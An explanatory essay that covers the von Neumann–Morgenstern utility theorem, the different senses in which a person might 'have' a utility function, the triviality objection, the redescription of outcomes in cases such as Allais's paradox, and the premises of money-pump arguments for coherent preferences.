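# Do Human Beings Have a Utility Function?

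## Preferences, utility functions and the theorem that connects them

People want many different things and cannot have all of them. Someone with a free Saturday, for example, may have to choose between sleeping late, visiting a sister, earning overtime pay and finishing a novel. It is natural to suppose that such choices follow a single scale, which ranks everything the person might get, and that the person takes the highest-ranked option available. Economists and decision theorists call a numerical scale of this kind a utility function. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, gave an exact form to the question of whether human beings have one. It set out conditions on a person's preferences that determine whether such a numerical scale exists.

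### Rankings

A preference relation records, for each pair of options, whether a person prefers one, prefers the other, is indifferent between them, or has no ranking of them. The options may be drinks, jobs or whole states of the world. The relation contains no numbers, and the preferences in it may be inconsistent with one another.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. The utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists if and only if the preference relation is complete (it ranks every pair or counts the two as equally good) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). If preferences meet both conditions, we can line the options up from worst to best,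 let ties share a place, and use the place numbers as utilities. Conversely, if someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle, no utility function could represent those preferences, because A's number would have to be greater than B's, B's greater than C's, and C's greater than A's, which would make A's number greater than itself.

Ordinal utilities show only the order of a person's preferences. *Preference*, a textbook chapter, points out that if a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, we can assign the drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 0 and −8. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, the "ordinalists", held that utility could only ever be ordinal, because a person's choices were the only secure evidence for it and choices gave only an order.

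This limitation matters when there is risk. Suppose one coin toss is between options numbered 2 and 4, and another is between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first toss. Changing the best option's number from 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order, so the new numbers are as good as the old ones, but the averages are now 3 and 5, which favours the second toss. Comparing gambles by their averages therefore requires numbers that represent more than the order of the options.

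### Putting numbers on three outcomes

The philosopher Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that a person's attitudes to gambles supply the missing information, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later gave a simpler version of the idea. Their illustration is again tea, coffee and milk, liked in that order. A person chooses between a cup of coffee and a glass that has an equal chance of being filled with tea or milk. Someone who takes the coffee places it above the midpoint between the other two. This shows that the step from milk to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee to tea, without anyone having to ask how strong the person's feelings are.

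Varying the odds turns this comparison into a measurement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. These two assignments are free, like the choice to mark freezing water 0 and boiling water 100 on a thermometer. Then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. With *p* close to 1 the traveller gambles, and with *p* close to 0 the traveller takes Bangkok. Suppose the point of indifference is at *p* = 3/4. Then Bangkok's utility is

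3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

The left-hand side is the gamble's expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. According to expected-utility theory, people prefer one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

One can use the number 0.75, obtained from one choice, to predict others. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375. The traveller should therefore find it exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, and prefer it to a gamble with only a 1/3 chance of Cardiff. If the traveller's actual preferences differ, the calibration has failed, and no other choice of numbers will fix it.

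Bangkok's utility of 0.75 depends partly on the convention of setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If Amsterdam were set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to be 4. Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both scales, and that relative position is a fact about the traveller.

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 |
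| Cardiff | 1 | 5 |
| Bangkok ÷ Cardiff | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| (Bangkok − Amsterdam) ÷ (Cardiff − Bangkok) | 3 | 3 |

Both scales imply the same choices by the traveller, but Bangkok is worth 75 per cent of Cardiff on one and 80 per cent on the other, so there is no answer to what fraction of Cardiff it is really worth. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Only ratios of differences are meaningful. The same is true of temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. No temperature is twice another on both scales (10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit), but a rise that is twice another on one scale is also twice as large on the other.

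The numbers therefore have no natural zero, and we cannot compare one person's with another's. Two travellers may both be indifferent at 3/4 even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other dislikes all the options but dislikes Cardiff least.

### The theorem

The calibration assumed that the traveller ranks gambles by expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which that assumption is justified. It is a representation theorem, which means it proves that preferences can be described by a utility function if and only if they meet certain conditions. These conditions apply to the preferences alone and don't mention utility. The usual modern statement of the theorem has four.

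1. Completeness: the person ranks every pair of options or counts the two as equally good. Someone who cannot say whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and who does not think the two equally good either, fails it.
2. Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Maurice, a character in *Preference*, fails it: he prefers Rome to the mountains because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains to home because staying in would be cowardly.
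3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people think that they would accept no risk of death, however small, for ten dollars, which would break the condition, but the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
4. Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

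The theorem also needs a technical assumption: a gamble whose prizes are further gambles counts as the one-stage gamble with the same overall odds. Given this assumption, the theorem is that a person's preferences over gambles on a finite set of outcomes meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function always gives the preferred gamble the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Preferences that meet all the conditions are called coherent.

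The proof that these conditions yield a utility function repeats the calibration for every outcome. Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes from best to worst. By continuity, each outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the original outcome's utility. By independence, replacing any prize in a larger gamble with its equivalent gamble doesn't change the larger gamble's rank. This is how an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam became a 3/8 chance of Cardiff. Replacing every prize reduces each gamble to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility. The person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

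Conversely, if the numbers exist, the first two conditions hold because any two numbers are comparable and "greater than" is transitive. Continuity holds because any number between two others is a weighted average of them. Independence holds because the C terms cancel when we compare *p·u*(A) + (1 − *p*)*·u*(C) with *p·u*(B) + (1 − *p*)*·u*(C), so the ranking depends only on A and B.

The second direction gives a reason to doubt that human beings have a utility function. A person with a utility function of this sort cannot violate any of the conditions, so a single real violation shows that no function, however complicated, represents all of that person's preferences. A function may still represent the preferences not involved in the violation. Slips of the tongue, changes of taste between questions, and questions that offer different things under one name do not count as real violations.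 For example, Maurice may see staying home instead of going to the mountains as a different option from staying home instead of going to Rome. In that case he has more than three options, and the cycle disappears.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were less sure of their conditions than some later users of the theorem have been, and they doubted completeness in particular. They wrote that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equally desirable, and they thought this was a question of fact that deserved study. Without completeness, they thought, utility would become many-dimensional, "a more complicated and less satisfactory set-up". They also asked whether they had proved too much, since a person might enjoy or dread taking a chance in itself. They replied that they had practically defined utility as whatever it is legitimate to average,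 and that a separate utility of gambling could not be stated without contradiction in their framework. The utility numbers therefore summarise a person's preferences, if those preferences meet the conditions. They do not measure pleasure, and nobody has to consult them in order to choose.

The 1944 book relies on independence without stating it. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Peter Fishburn and Peter Wakker, 1995) traces how this happened. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied their mixing operation to whole classes of equally good gambles instead of to single gambles. That makes sense only if swapping a gamble for an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture, which is the independence condition. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published the condition in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud explained in 1952 where the book had assumed it.

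Critics of expected-utility theory have often challenged this condition. Seak, Jain and colleagues observed violations of it in both humans and monkeys (*Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates*), and Ihor Kendiukhov argued that a person can drop it without becoming irrational or open to exploitation (*On The Independence Axiom*, 2026).

### Who has asked, and why

Economists want to infer welfare from choices. If a person's choices reveal a utility function, an economist can call a policy good for that person when it moves them up their own scale, without having an opinion about what people ought to want. If no function fits, it is unclear what the choices are evidence of. Philosophers of rationality ask whether a reasonable person has to meet the conditions at all. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) defends the conditions by trying to show that anyone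 who violates them could end up paying for something they could have kept for free, though for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost of this kind. A third group works in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies goal-directed agents in the abstract. Its members hoped to build machines that act on human values, so they needed to know what "human values" could refer to. Much of this discussion takes place on the forum LessWrong, whose index page *Utility Functions* lists posts from 2007 to 2026. In the page's introduction, the editors take it as settled that human drives are not coherent. The essay *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) starts from the same view, that humans do not maximise utility functions, and asks what brains do instead.

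The forum post *Humans don't generally have utility functions* briefly makes the case, developed further elsewhere, that human choices contain cycles and other violations of the conditions, so no utility function represents them. On this argument, a person who chooses this way could also be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off with nothing in return. One reply is that a consistent set of wants lies beneath the errors. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) suggested in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* that it might lie in one of several brain systems that jointly determine what a person does. The objection to this reply is that the same brain processes produce both the wants and the inconsistent choices, so removing the errors would also remove some of the wants.

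## What it would mean for a person to have a utility function

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open what it would take for a person to have a utility function. People who disagree about whether human beings have one often mean different things by "have", which is used in at least four senses.

1. The descriptive claim: some utility function fits the person's choices. The person chooses as if maximising it, whatever goes on inside.
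2. The causal claim: some quantity in the person's brain plays the part of a utility function, and the person chooses as they do because of it.
3. The interpretive claim: attributing a certain utility function to the person makes the best sense of them as a whole, including what they say, feel and regret.
4. The reflective claim: the person would settle on a utility function if they thought about their wants for long enough.

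Suppose that Nora eats in a canteen that offers two dishes a day out of curry, pasta and soup. To avoid thinking about lunch, she takes whichever dish comes first in the alphabet. Her choices are complete and transitive, and a function that gives curry 3, pasta 2 and soup 1 fits every lunch she has had there. The descriptive claim is therefore true of her, at least for these dishes, but the causal claim is false, because nothing in her brain assigns curry a higher value than soup. If the canteen renamed the soup "broth", she would start taking it instead of the curry. Her friends know that she cooks soup at home every weekend and would say she wants soup most, so the best interpretation of her conflicts with the function that fits her lunches. None of this settles whether she would arrive at any ranking on reflection.

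Now suppose she stops choosing alphabetically and chooses by taste. Some process in her brain consistently assigns soup a higher value than curry, but when the queue is long she grabs the curry out of habit. She therefore sometimes chooses soup over curry and sometimes curry over soup. No function on the three dishes fits these choices, even though the values in her brain never change. The hidden utility function that Muehlhauser proposes would likewise consist of values in the brain that a person's choices don't always follow.

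Even if a utility function fit a person's choices perfectly, that would not settle whether it describes something in the person's mind that helps cause them. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, separates constructivists, who think that preferences come first and the numbers only represent them, from realists, who think that the numbers stand for something psychological that helps cause the preferences. Elliott mainly discusses probabilities, but one of the constructions also involves utilities. A bet on the weather illustrates it. One gambler thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely and values winnings the same in either. Another thinks the chance of rain is only 1/4 but values winnings three times as much on a wet day. The second gambler therefore gives the same weight to a wet-day prize (1/4 × 3) as to a dry-day prize (3/4 × 1), just as the first does,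 so the two accept exactly the same bets. Constructivists think the gamblers differ only in the numbers used to describe them, while realists think their minds differ. Elliott agrees with the realists about this case, but treats some other changes in the numbers as only a change of notation.

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg deny, for related reasons, that representation theorems can establish what utilities are. If they are right, choice experiments provide direct evidence about the descriptive claim but only indirect evidence about the others.

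Conflating the claims also causes practical problems. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the hypothetical example of readers who distrust extrapolating a function from someone's deliberation and then optimising it hard, and who therefore also reject every ranking and every cost-benefit analysis.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, advises colleagues to avoid the phrase "the human's utility function" when possible. People are made of atoms, and no utility function comes attached to the atoms. We attribute preferences to people because this is a convenient way to model them, and there may be several such models, each with a different set of preferences. Steiner would rather people specify the process used to infer a person's values. Nora's case supports this advice, since "her utility function" could mean the alphabetical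 one or the one with soup at the top.

One reader objected that there is a fact about how a given person would react to any situation, such as a cat being in the room, so a function from situations to reactions must exist. It does, and this leads to the best-known argument that the question of whether people have a utility function is empty.

### A function that fits any behaviour

Let *h* stand for everything that has happened up to some moment, and let *b*(*h*) be what the person then does. Define

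*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = *b*(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

In every situation the person takes the action with the highest *U*, because we chose *U* to make that true. A comment on the LessWrong post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* defends utility models on the ground that this construction converts almost any model of an agent into one that maximises utility. Rohin Shah had used the same idea in an argument about advanced AI, and Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates it with a creature that lies twitching on the ground, whose utility function assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes. A constant function is simpler still. If it assigns 5 to every outcome, anything a person does maximises it, because no outcome scores higher.

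If functions like these count, everyone has a utility function, and so does a stone rolling downhill. According to the triviality objection, the descriptive claim therefore has no content.

The constant function gives every option the same number, so it misrepresents Nora if she prefers soup to curry even slightly. It fits her behaviour only if we assume she has no preferences at all.

The function *U*, which assigns 1 to whatever the person did, fits any behaviour, so saying that Nora maximises *U* rules out nothing. Nobody can use it to predict her choices, because to fill in its value for tomorrow's lunch we would already need to know what she will eat. On LessWrong it has the nickname "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. An ordinary utility function is much more restrictive. Ten dishes make 45 pairs, and there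 are 2⁴⁵ ways, about 35 trillion, to pick one dish from each pair. Only 3,628,800 of these patterns follow a ranking of the ten dishes, so saying that Nora has a utility function over the dishes, with no ties, rules out all but about one pattern in ten million.

The commenter who introduced the nickname also denied that *U* is a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, but left the proof as an exercise. Their kind of utility function gives an outcome the same number in every gamble, as it did with Bangkok for the traveller. *U* instead gives numbers to actions in situations. Choosing soup gets 1 on the day Nora takes it and 0 on the day she leaves it, so soup itself has no utility.

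A defender may say that the real outcomes are the pairs, such as "taking soup on Tuesday, after everything that has happened". The theorem would then require Nora to rank gambles between Tuesday's soup and Thursday's curry, each with its own complete history. Her behaviour contains no such ranking, because offering her that gamble would change the history. Where we can guess her preferences, *U* gets them wrong. It assigns 1 to everything she does, so it rates her tooth extraction as highly as her wedding.

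Grace's own reply concerns what happens inside the agent. Two cars are parked in separate driveways, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from the street, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. Likewise, a utility function may fit everything an agent has done so far even though the agent's motives conflict, and that conflict gives the agent a reason to change.

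Grace's other example is an assistant that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The client now pays $6 and cannot attend the classes. Some utility function fits these purchases, perhaps one on which the assistant values agreeing to things. But if the assistant wants its client to have a gym and keep their money, and weighs those wants differently at each step, it has a problem that the fitted function doesn't show. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a creature corresponds to a preference, and the strength of this reply depends on how well that question can be answered.

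These replies rule out *U* as a description of anybody. The descriptive claim is still incomplete until someone says what the outcomes are, and the choice of outcomes matters. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been inconsistent about where to be. In Grace's telling, the airline cries "I money pumped you!", but the traveller is unmoved, having wanted a few days in Paris and then to go home. Here it is obviously right to use the finer description, which counts the whole trip as the outcome rather than each location.

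### How finely to describe outcomes

The economist Amartya Sen gave a similar case, which Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss at length in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* An acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the guest would rather go than stay away. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the guest stays away. This breaks the contraction condition, a requirement even more basic than transitivity: whatever a person picks from a long menu, they should still pick from a shorter menu that contains it. Staying away is on both menus, but the guest picks it only from the longer one. However, the guest has learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine. The inconsistency disappears once we distinguish "tea with an ordinary acquaintance" from "tea with an acquaintance who serves cocaine".

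The same device works on gambles. In a thought experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 500 million gamble in the second. No expected-utility function allows both. The first choice requires

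0.11 *u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.01 *u*(0),

and the second requires the reverse.

Both of Allais's choices can maximise expected utility if we treat getting nothing after turning down a sure 100 million as a different outcome from ordinary nothing. It is worse because the person will regret the choice. We can assign a utility of 0 to ordinary nothing, 0.9 to 100 million, 1 to 500 million, and −0.5 to nothing after turning down the sure thing. The first gamble is then worth 0.10 + 0.801 − 0.005 = 0.896, which is less than the 0.9 of the sure thing. In the second choice, the 500 million gamble is worth 0.10 and the 100 million gamble only 0.099.

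Baccelli and Mongin think this rescue is much weaker than it looks. The two decisions no longer share an outcome called "nothing", so independence holds only trivially, because it places no restriction on the pair. The redescription also leaves the theory unfinished, since the theorem needs rankings of every gamble over the new outcomes. It is unclear what it would mean to offer "nothing after turning down a sure thing" as a prize to somebody who never had a sure thing to turn down. Baccelli and Mongin tried to fill the gap with existing theories of regret and disappointment, and found that the resulting theory either keeps the expected-utility condition or reproduces Allais's choices, but never does both.

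Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a method for removing any cycle of preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the method splits A into "A when the alternative is B", ranked above B, and "A when the alternative is C", ranked below C. This seems fair for Maurice, who would find it cowardly to stay at home instead of going to the mountains. But Filipović also describes Herb, an investor who wants only a high return, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault's, Renault's to Volkswagen's and Volkswagen's to Fiat's, because he hates the thought of Fiat whenever Volkswagen is the alternative. The method makes Herb's preferences consistent too. If it can always be used, transitivity rules out nothing, and the triviality objection applies again.

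In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's case meets this condition if staying home really would be cowardly, since cowardice makes the outcome worse. Herb's does not, because a Fiat share pays the same dividend whatever was listed next to it.

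Suppose a shop sells a toaster for £40, and a shopper who values it at £35 doesn't buy it. The shop then puts a £90 model beside it, and the same shopper now values the £40 toaster at £45 and buys it. This breaks the contraction condition, since the shopper chooses the £40 toaster when the £90 model is also on offer but chooses no toaster when it isn't. To avoid the violation, we would have to count the toaster bought alone and the toaster bought beside a dearer one as different outcomes, though the toaster works the same at home either way. Filipović mentions a case in which Broome refuses to split an outcome because the comparison only brings other considerations to mind and leaves the outcome as good as it was. The toaster seems similar. On Broome's test it is one outcome to which the shopper gives two values, so the shopper has no utility function that covers it.

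The verdict depends on the details, though. The shopper may infer from a £90 price tag that decent toasters cost more than expected. Their beliefs have then changed, much as the cocaine changed the guest's beliefs about the host, but their values may be the same. An alternative may also make the option itself worse. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) point out that a salad may be less attractive within sight and smell of a grilling steak. Someone who has to eat the salad there while longing for the steak has a worse meal, which seems a good reason to count it as a different outcome.

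It is also unclear how often shoppers behave like the one with the toaster. In a well-known related finding, the attraction effect, adding an inferior product to a menu makes a similar but better product more popular. According to *The Limits of Attraction*, this effect appears mainly when every feature is given as a number, as with a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning, and typically disappears when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room.

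Feelings are harder for Broome's test to handle than beliefs are. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that he would stay at home and watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after refusing to visit real ones. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred or the toaster buyer's pleasure in having been thrifty should not. If it doesn't count, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore something he minds. To decide such cases, Broome would need a list of the feelings it is rational to care about, which a theory of consistency cannot supply.

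The philosopher James Dreier would ask the person. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes Dreier asking Maurice whether he chooses as he does because he cares how one option relates to the other. If Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. Most toaster buyers would fail this test, because they would be embarrassed to learn that the £90 model had influenced their choice and would not claim to have wanted a toaster displayed beside a more expensive one. Herb, however, could sincerely answer yes. Mamou finds Dreier's criterion neither necessary nor sufficient, and holds that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent and leaves judging descriptions to a separate theory. Filipović replies that such a description would include Herb's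 hatreds, and so would count his preferences as rational.

Much of this dispute is about rationality, but having a utility function requires less than being rational. If Herb really does care which shares stand side by side, his utility function is strange, but that is no evidence that he lacks one. The descriptive claim requires that someone fix a description of the outcomes in advance and keep to it. The finer outcomes in Allais's case partly pass this test, because they yield a new prediction. If regret explains the choices, people should value the first gamble a little more when no sure thing is on offer, at 0.901 instead of 0.896 on the numbers above. Likewise, if the shopper values owning a toaster bought beside a more expensive one, they should be disappointed to learn that the £90 model was an empty box. If they don't care, the finer description has only renamed the inconsistency.

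Filipović prefers to stop splitting outcomes and accept that people's preferences need to be transitive only in some domains. On that view, Maurice has no utility function over his three holidays, and he is not irrational for lacking one.

### A function for each moment

Another way to defend the claim that people have utility functions is to suppose that these functions change over time. A person might have a consistent one at any given moment and a different one shortly afterwards. Nora's choice of soup on Tuesday would then come from one function and her choice of curry on Thursday from another.

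If the function may change in any way between one choice and the next, it can fit every sequence of choices, which is the Texas Sharpshooter again. Even a cycle fits, because it takes at least three choices and the function can change between them. The suggestion rules something out only if we limit how fast the function changes or say what changes it. Samuelson and Swinkels observe that cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry, and we can use this regularity to predict what people will eat at a party. But once we can say how the value of cashews depends on where the bowl is, we can use a single stable function of nuts and surroundings instead of a new function for each moment.

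The suggestion that a person has a utility function can also be about all the choices they would make at one instant, most of which they never get to make. A rough test would be to give someone a sheet of thirty choices and promise to carry out one at random. A cycle in their answers would count against even a momentary function, unless their wants changed while they were filling in the sheet. A person could pass this test and still have a function that depends on the shop display. A shopper cannot see the toaster with and without its neighbour at the same instant, so they could have a different consistent function for each display.

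The remaining claim is therefore that a person has a utility function for short stretches of time in fixed surroundings. This may well be true of many people, but it is too weak for some of the purposes that made utility functions attractive. An economist who judges a pension reform by someone's own utility function needs that function to last until the pension arrives. A host who puts the cashews away at seven so as not to eat them at eight has one function at seven and another at eight, and the claim alone is no basis for deciding which one a well-meaning friend should follow.

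A reader commenting on *Do Humans Want Things?*, a LessWrong post on how framing affects choice, argues that it is premature to infer from people's inconsistent wants that they want nothing. Perhaps someone just wants the taste of tea and adapts that desire to whatever cup is at hand. Their choices among cups could look erratic for years, even though whether they drank tea would be quite predictable.

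## The money-pump argument, premise by premise

If someone's preferences form a cycle, no utility function represents them. Defenders of the money-pump argument want to show that the cycle is also a fault in the person who has it. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955, and Gustafsson retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A university dean has three contracts to offer a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the title is better and the pay is only a little lower. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large.

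Suppose the candidate holds A and the dean charges $1 for each exchange. The candidate exchanges A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The candidate now holds the original contract, is $3 poorer, and still prefers C to A, so the dean can start over.

Cycles can arise from ordinary tastes. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar in coffee and two, or between two and three, and prefer less sugar whenever the taste is the same. If they can tell one lump from three and like the sweeter cup better, they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

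The argument against such people has five premises.

1. Their preferences govern each choice, so they accept any exchange for something they prefer.
2. A strict preference is worth some payment, however small.
3. Their preferences stay the same throughout the trades.
4. They do not avoid the series of trades.
5. Accepting a sure loss that one could have avoided shows irrationality.

The second premise is fairly safe. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates the pump with pizza toppings, and the person pays only a penny, for just one of the three swaps. For anyone who doubts that a topping is worth a penny, the essay suggests a stronger preference, such as not having one's house burn down. The person could also give up time, or anything else they care about, instead of money. If they care only about things that come in whole units, they can accept a small chance of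 losing one.

Several philosophers have objected to the third premise because people can revise their preferences. That is true, but if someone has to give up their cyclic preferences to stop losing money, the objection hardly defends those preferences.

### Seeing the trades coming

The simple pump works only on people who treat each offer as if it were the last. A candidate who knows the dean's whole plan can work backwards from the last exchange, where they would pay to swap B for A. They can see that accepting the second exchange would leave them with A and $3 poorer, and they would rather stop at C. So they pay $1 for C, refuse every later offer, and have a job they prefer to the one they started with.

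Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump that works on people who look ahead. The candidate again starts with A, and knows from the beginning that the dean will make up to three offers:

1. Pay $1, keep A, and hear no more offers.
2. If the candidate refuses, exchange A for B at no charge, and hear no more offers.
3. If the candidate refuses that too, exchange A for C at no charge.

At the third offer the candidate would take C, which they prefer to A. So the second offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less a dollar and B. They prefer A to B by more than a dollar, so they pay. Yet they could have kept A and the dollar by refusing all three offers.

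Earlier pumps of this kind needed the doubtful assumption that the victim would go on trusting their own future rationality even after doing something irrational. Here the reasoning ends at the first offer, so a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose the candidate could rationally refuse both of the first two offers. They would then still be rational at the third offer, and would take C. But if they foresee ending up with C and prefer B, they would be irrational to refuse B at the second offer, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning, one step earlier, shows that they would be irrational to refuse the first offer. If the preferences remain cyclic when every option comes with the same small sum of money, a longer series of offers can make the candidate pay more than a million dollars.

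One might object that the candidate did nothing wrong by paying, because they knew they would take B if they refused and so never had a real chance of keeping A for free. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given the candidate's preferences. But he is criticising the cycle in those preferences, which is the only thing that stops the candidate from refusing all three offers.

Arif Ahmed has defended cyclic preferences using a different rule of choice, under which people avoid any step that could lead to a result they would reject if they compared all the possible results. Nobody would choose A less a dollar over A itself, so a candidate who follows this rule turns down the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the backward reasoning still shows that the refusal is irrational. He also constructs a pump with gambles in which every available first step leads to a result the rule is meant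 to avoid, so the rule gives no protection.

### Sticking to a plan

The candidate might instead decide at the outset to refuse all three offers, and then do so. This policy, known as resolute choice, avoids the money pump because the candidate keeps A and the dollar. But it is hard to explain why the candidate should refuse the third offer, since they prefer C to A, C is free, and no further offers will follow.

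If the candidate refuses the third offer while still preferring C, they are choosing against their own preference. The plan made sense at the first offer because it led to something better than the alternatives then available, but at the third offer the only alternative is C, which they like more. If adopting the plan has made them prefer A to C, their preferences are no longer cyclic, which is what defenders of the argument wanted. If adopting the plan has somehow made them unable to accept C, they were able to bind themselves at the start, an option the original problem did not include. The dean could also charge enough for that option to make it unattractive.

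A better answer for the resolute candidate is that they care about keeping to their plans. They prefer C to A in general, but prefer "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having abandoned it". Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because a past decision is not a reason for anything once the grounds for it no longer hold. He acknowledges that ruling this out substantially restricts what people may care about and goes beyond a purely formal theory of consistency. Many people care about keeping resolutions, and they are not obviously mistaken. But this defence redescribes the outcomes, as the defence of Herb's share-buying did, and the candidate's preferences over the redescribed outcomes may not be cyclic. If they are not, the candidate would have coherent preferences, and the answer would not defend incoherent ones.

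Johanna Thoma raises the related objection that the argument uses two standards of success. When the candidate reasons backwards, they aim at each moment for whatever they prefer at that moment. But when we complain that they lost a dollar, we judge them by their preferences among the results that were open at the start. Neither standard alone supports the whole argument. Gustafsson answers that we can accept both, because they never conflict for people with coherent preferences. That is true, but it will persuade only those who already accept both. Someone who accepts only the first can say that the candidate did as well as possible at every step.

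Brian Hedden compares the candidate to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two rational people each act in their own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. We do not call those players irrational, he argues, so we should not blame a person whose earlier and later selves fail to cooperate. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the dilemma arises only if the players want different things. The candidate wants the same things at all three offers, and at each one knows what happened before.

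### Refusing to deal

Most people would soon become suspicious of the dean and leave. But leaving means turning down exchanges they want, so the first premise, that their preferences govern their choices, no longer holds.

The candidate may have an overriding dislike of being pumped. In the forward-looking pump, they then refuse to pay the first dollar, later accept B, and become an associate professor. Setting aside the indignity of being pumped, they would rather have been a full professor and a dollar poorer. Gustafsson considers the dislike irrational because the candidate can foresee that they will not keep A for free. As with caring about plans, this is a judgement about what people may reasonably mind.

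Refusing every deal is even more tempting when the offers never end. Suppose an exploiter offers slightly more money each time, forever, on the condition that anyone who accepts every offer must return it all and pay an extra sum. Each offer looks good to anyone who likes money, so even perfectly coherent people may seem open to exploitation, in which case the money-pump argument would count against their preferences too. Gustafsson replies that a person who looks ahead can see that accepting every offer ends in a loss, so rationality cannot require accepting them all.

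The example still requires a change to the fifth premise. Wherever a person stops, they could have had more by stopping one offer later, so even someone with faultless preferences must pass up a sure gain. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* treats choosing a "dominated strategy", one that does strictly worse than another available strategy, as the sign that something is wrong, but in the endless series every strategy is dominated. Gustafsson therefore counts only exploitation, knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free, as a sign of irrationality.

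### Misfortune or fault

Some critics accept that cyclic preferences can cost money but deny that this shows they are irrational. Richard Pettigrew points out that someone with cyclic preferences may think they are very unlikely ever to meet a person who would exploit them. Derek Parfit observed that cyclic preferences might also have good effects, and John Halstead observed that bad practical results need not be a sign of irrationality. For example, a person who cannot stand heights will do badly as a roofer, but nobody thinks this makes their preferences faulty.

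Gustafsson answers that the loss matters only as a symptom of irrational preferences, so its size and likelihood are irrelevant. He relies on the principle that rationality does not depend on luck. On this principle, if a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, including those where no exploiter appears.

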